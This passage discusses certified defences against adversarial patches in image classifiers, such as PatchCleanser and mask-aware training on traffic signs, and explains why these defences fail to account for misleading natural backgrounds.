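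Masking can fail badly when the object's identity depends on a small detail. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser to German traffic signs. PatchCleanser certified only 4.8% of images with ResNet-50 and 1.7% with a smaller CNN. For the smaller network, the error rate was about 3% with a mask at the border but 50% to 59% with a mask over the centre, because speed-limit signs look the same once the number is hidden.

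Under real patch attacks, the defence lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.6% to 74.6%. Saxena and colleagues then trained the network on images covered by the defence's pairs of masks, which raised certified accuracy to 60.0% and accuracy under attack to 85.7%. The defended network's accuracy on clean images fell from 96.1% to 93.7%, compared with 99.2% for the same network without masks or special training.

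### Why success on patches does not carry over to backgrounds

Certified defences work because one mask can cover all the misleading evidence, but the sky behind a ship is usually too large for one mask. In the invented example, a 64-pixel mask covers about four of the 49 positions, so it lowers the lead of "plane" from 52 points to 36 at best. All 36 masked copies would get the label "plane", and PatchCleanser would return that label in the first round. Agreement between masks is therefore evidence that a small patch didn't cause the label, but a wide background still could have.

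Larger masks do not solve this, because they also hide more of the object. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy falls to 20.5% for a patch that covers a quarter of the image. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) treats a quarter as the practical limit, both for this reason and because a larger patch could hide some objects completely. In the example, sky fills 88% of the picture, well above that limit. An image also counts towards certified accuracy only if the classifier labels the clean version correctly, so an image misclassified because of its background can never count.

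Erasing a patch can also lose less useful information than erasing a natural background. The patch has already replaced the pixels beneath it, so a mask that covers it exactly loses nothing more. A natural background often helps the classifier, as it did on ImageNet-9, and erasing it removes that help even if the mask is perfect.

Natural backgrounds do not adapt to a defence as an attacker can, so a saliency map that fails against an informed attacker may still help diagnose ordinary errors. But the evidence from adversarial patches mostly concerns compact regions with an unusually strong effect, and saliency maps matched wide, blurred cues poorly even without an attacker.

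The closest natural equivalent of an attacker's patch is a compact background object, such as the seal and boat that made ResNet-50 more likely to label a shark "killer whale". Occlusion doesn't require the correct label and could find a small region that changes the predicted label when covered, but that region might be either the misleading boat or the shark itself.
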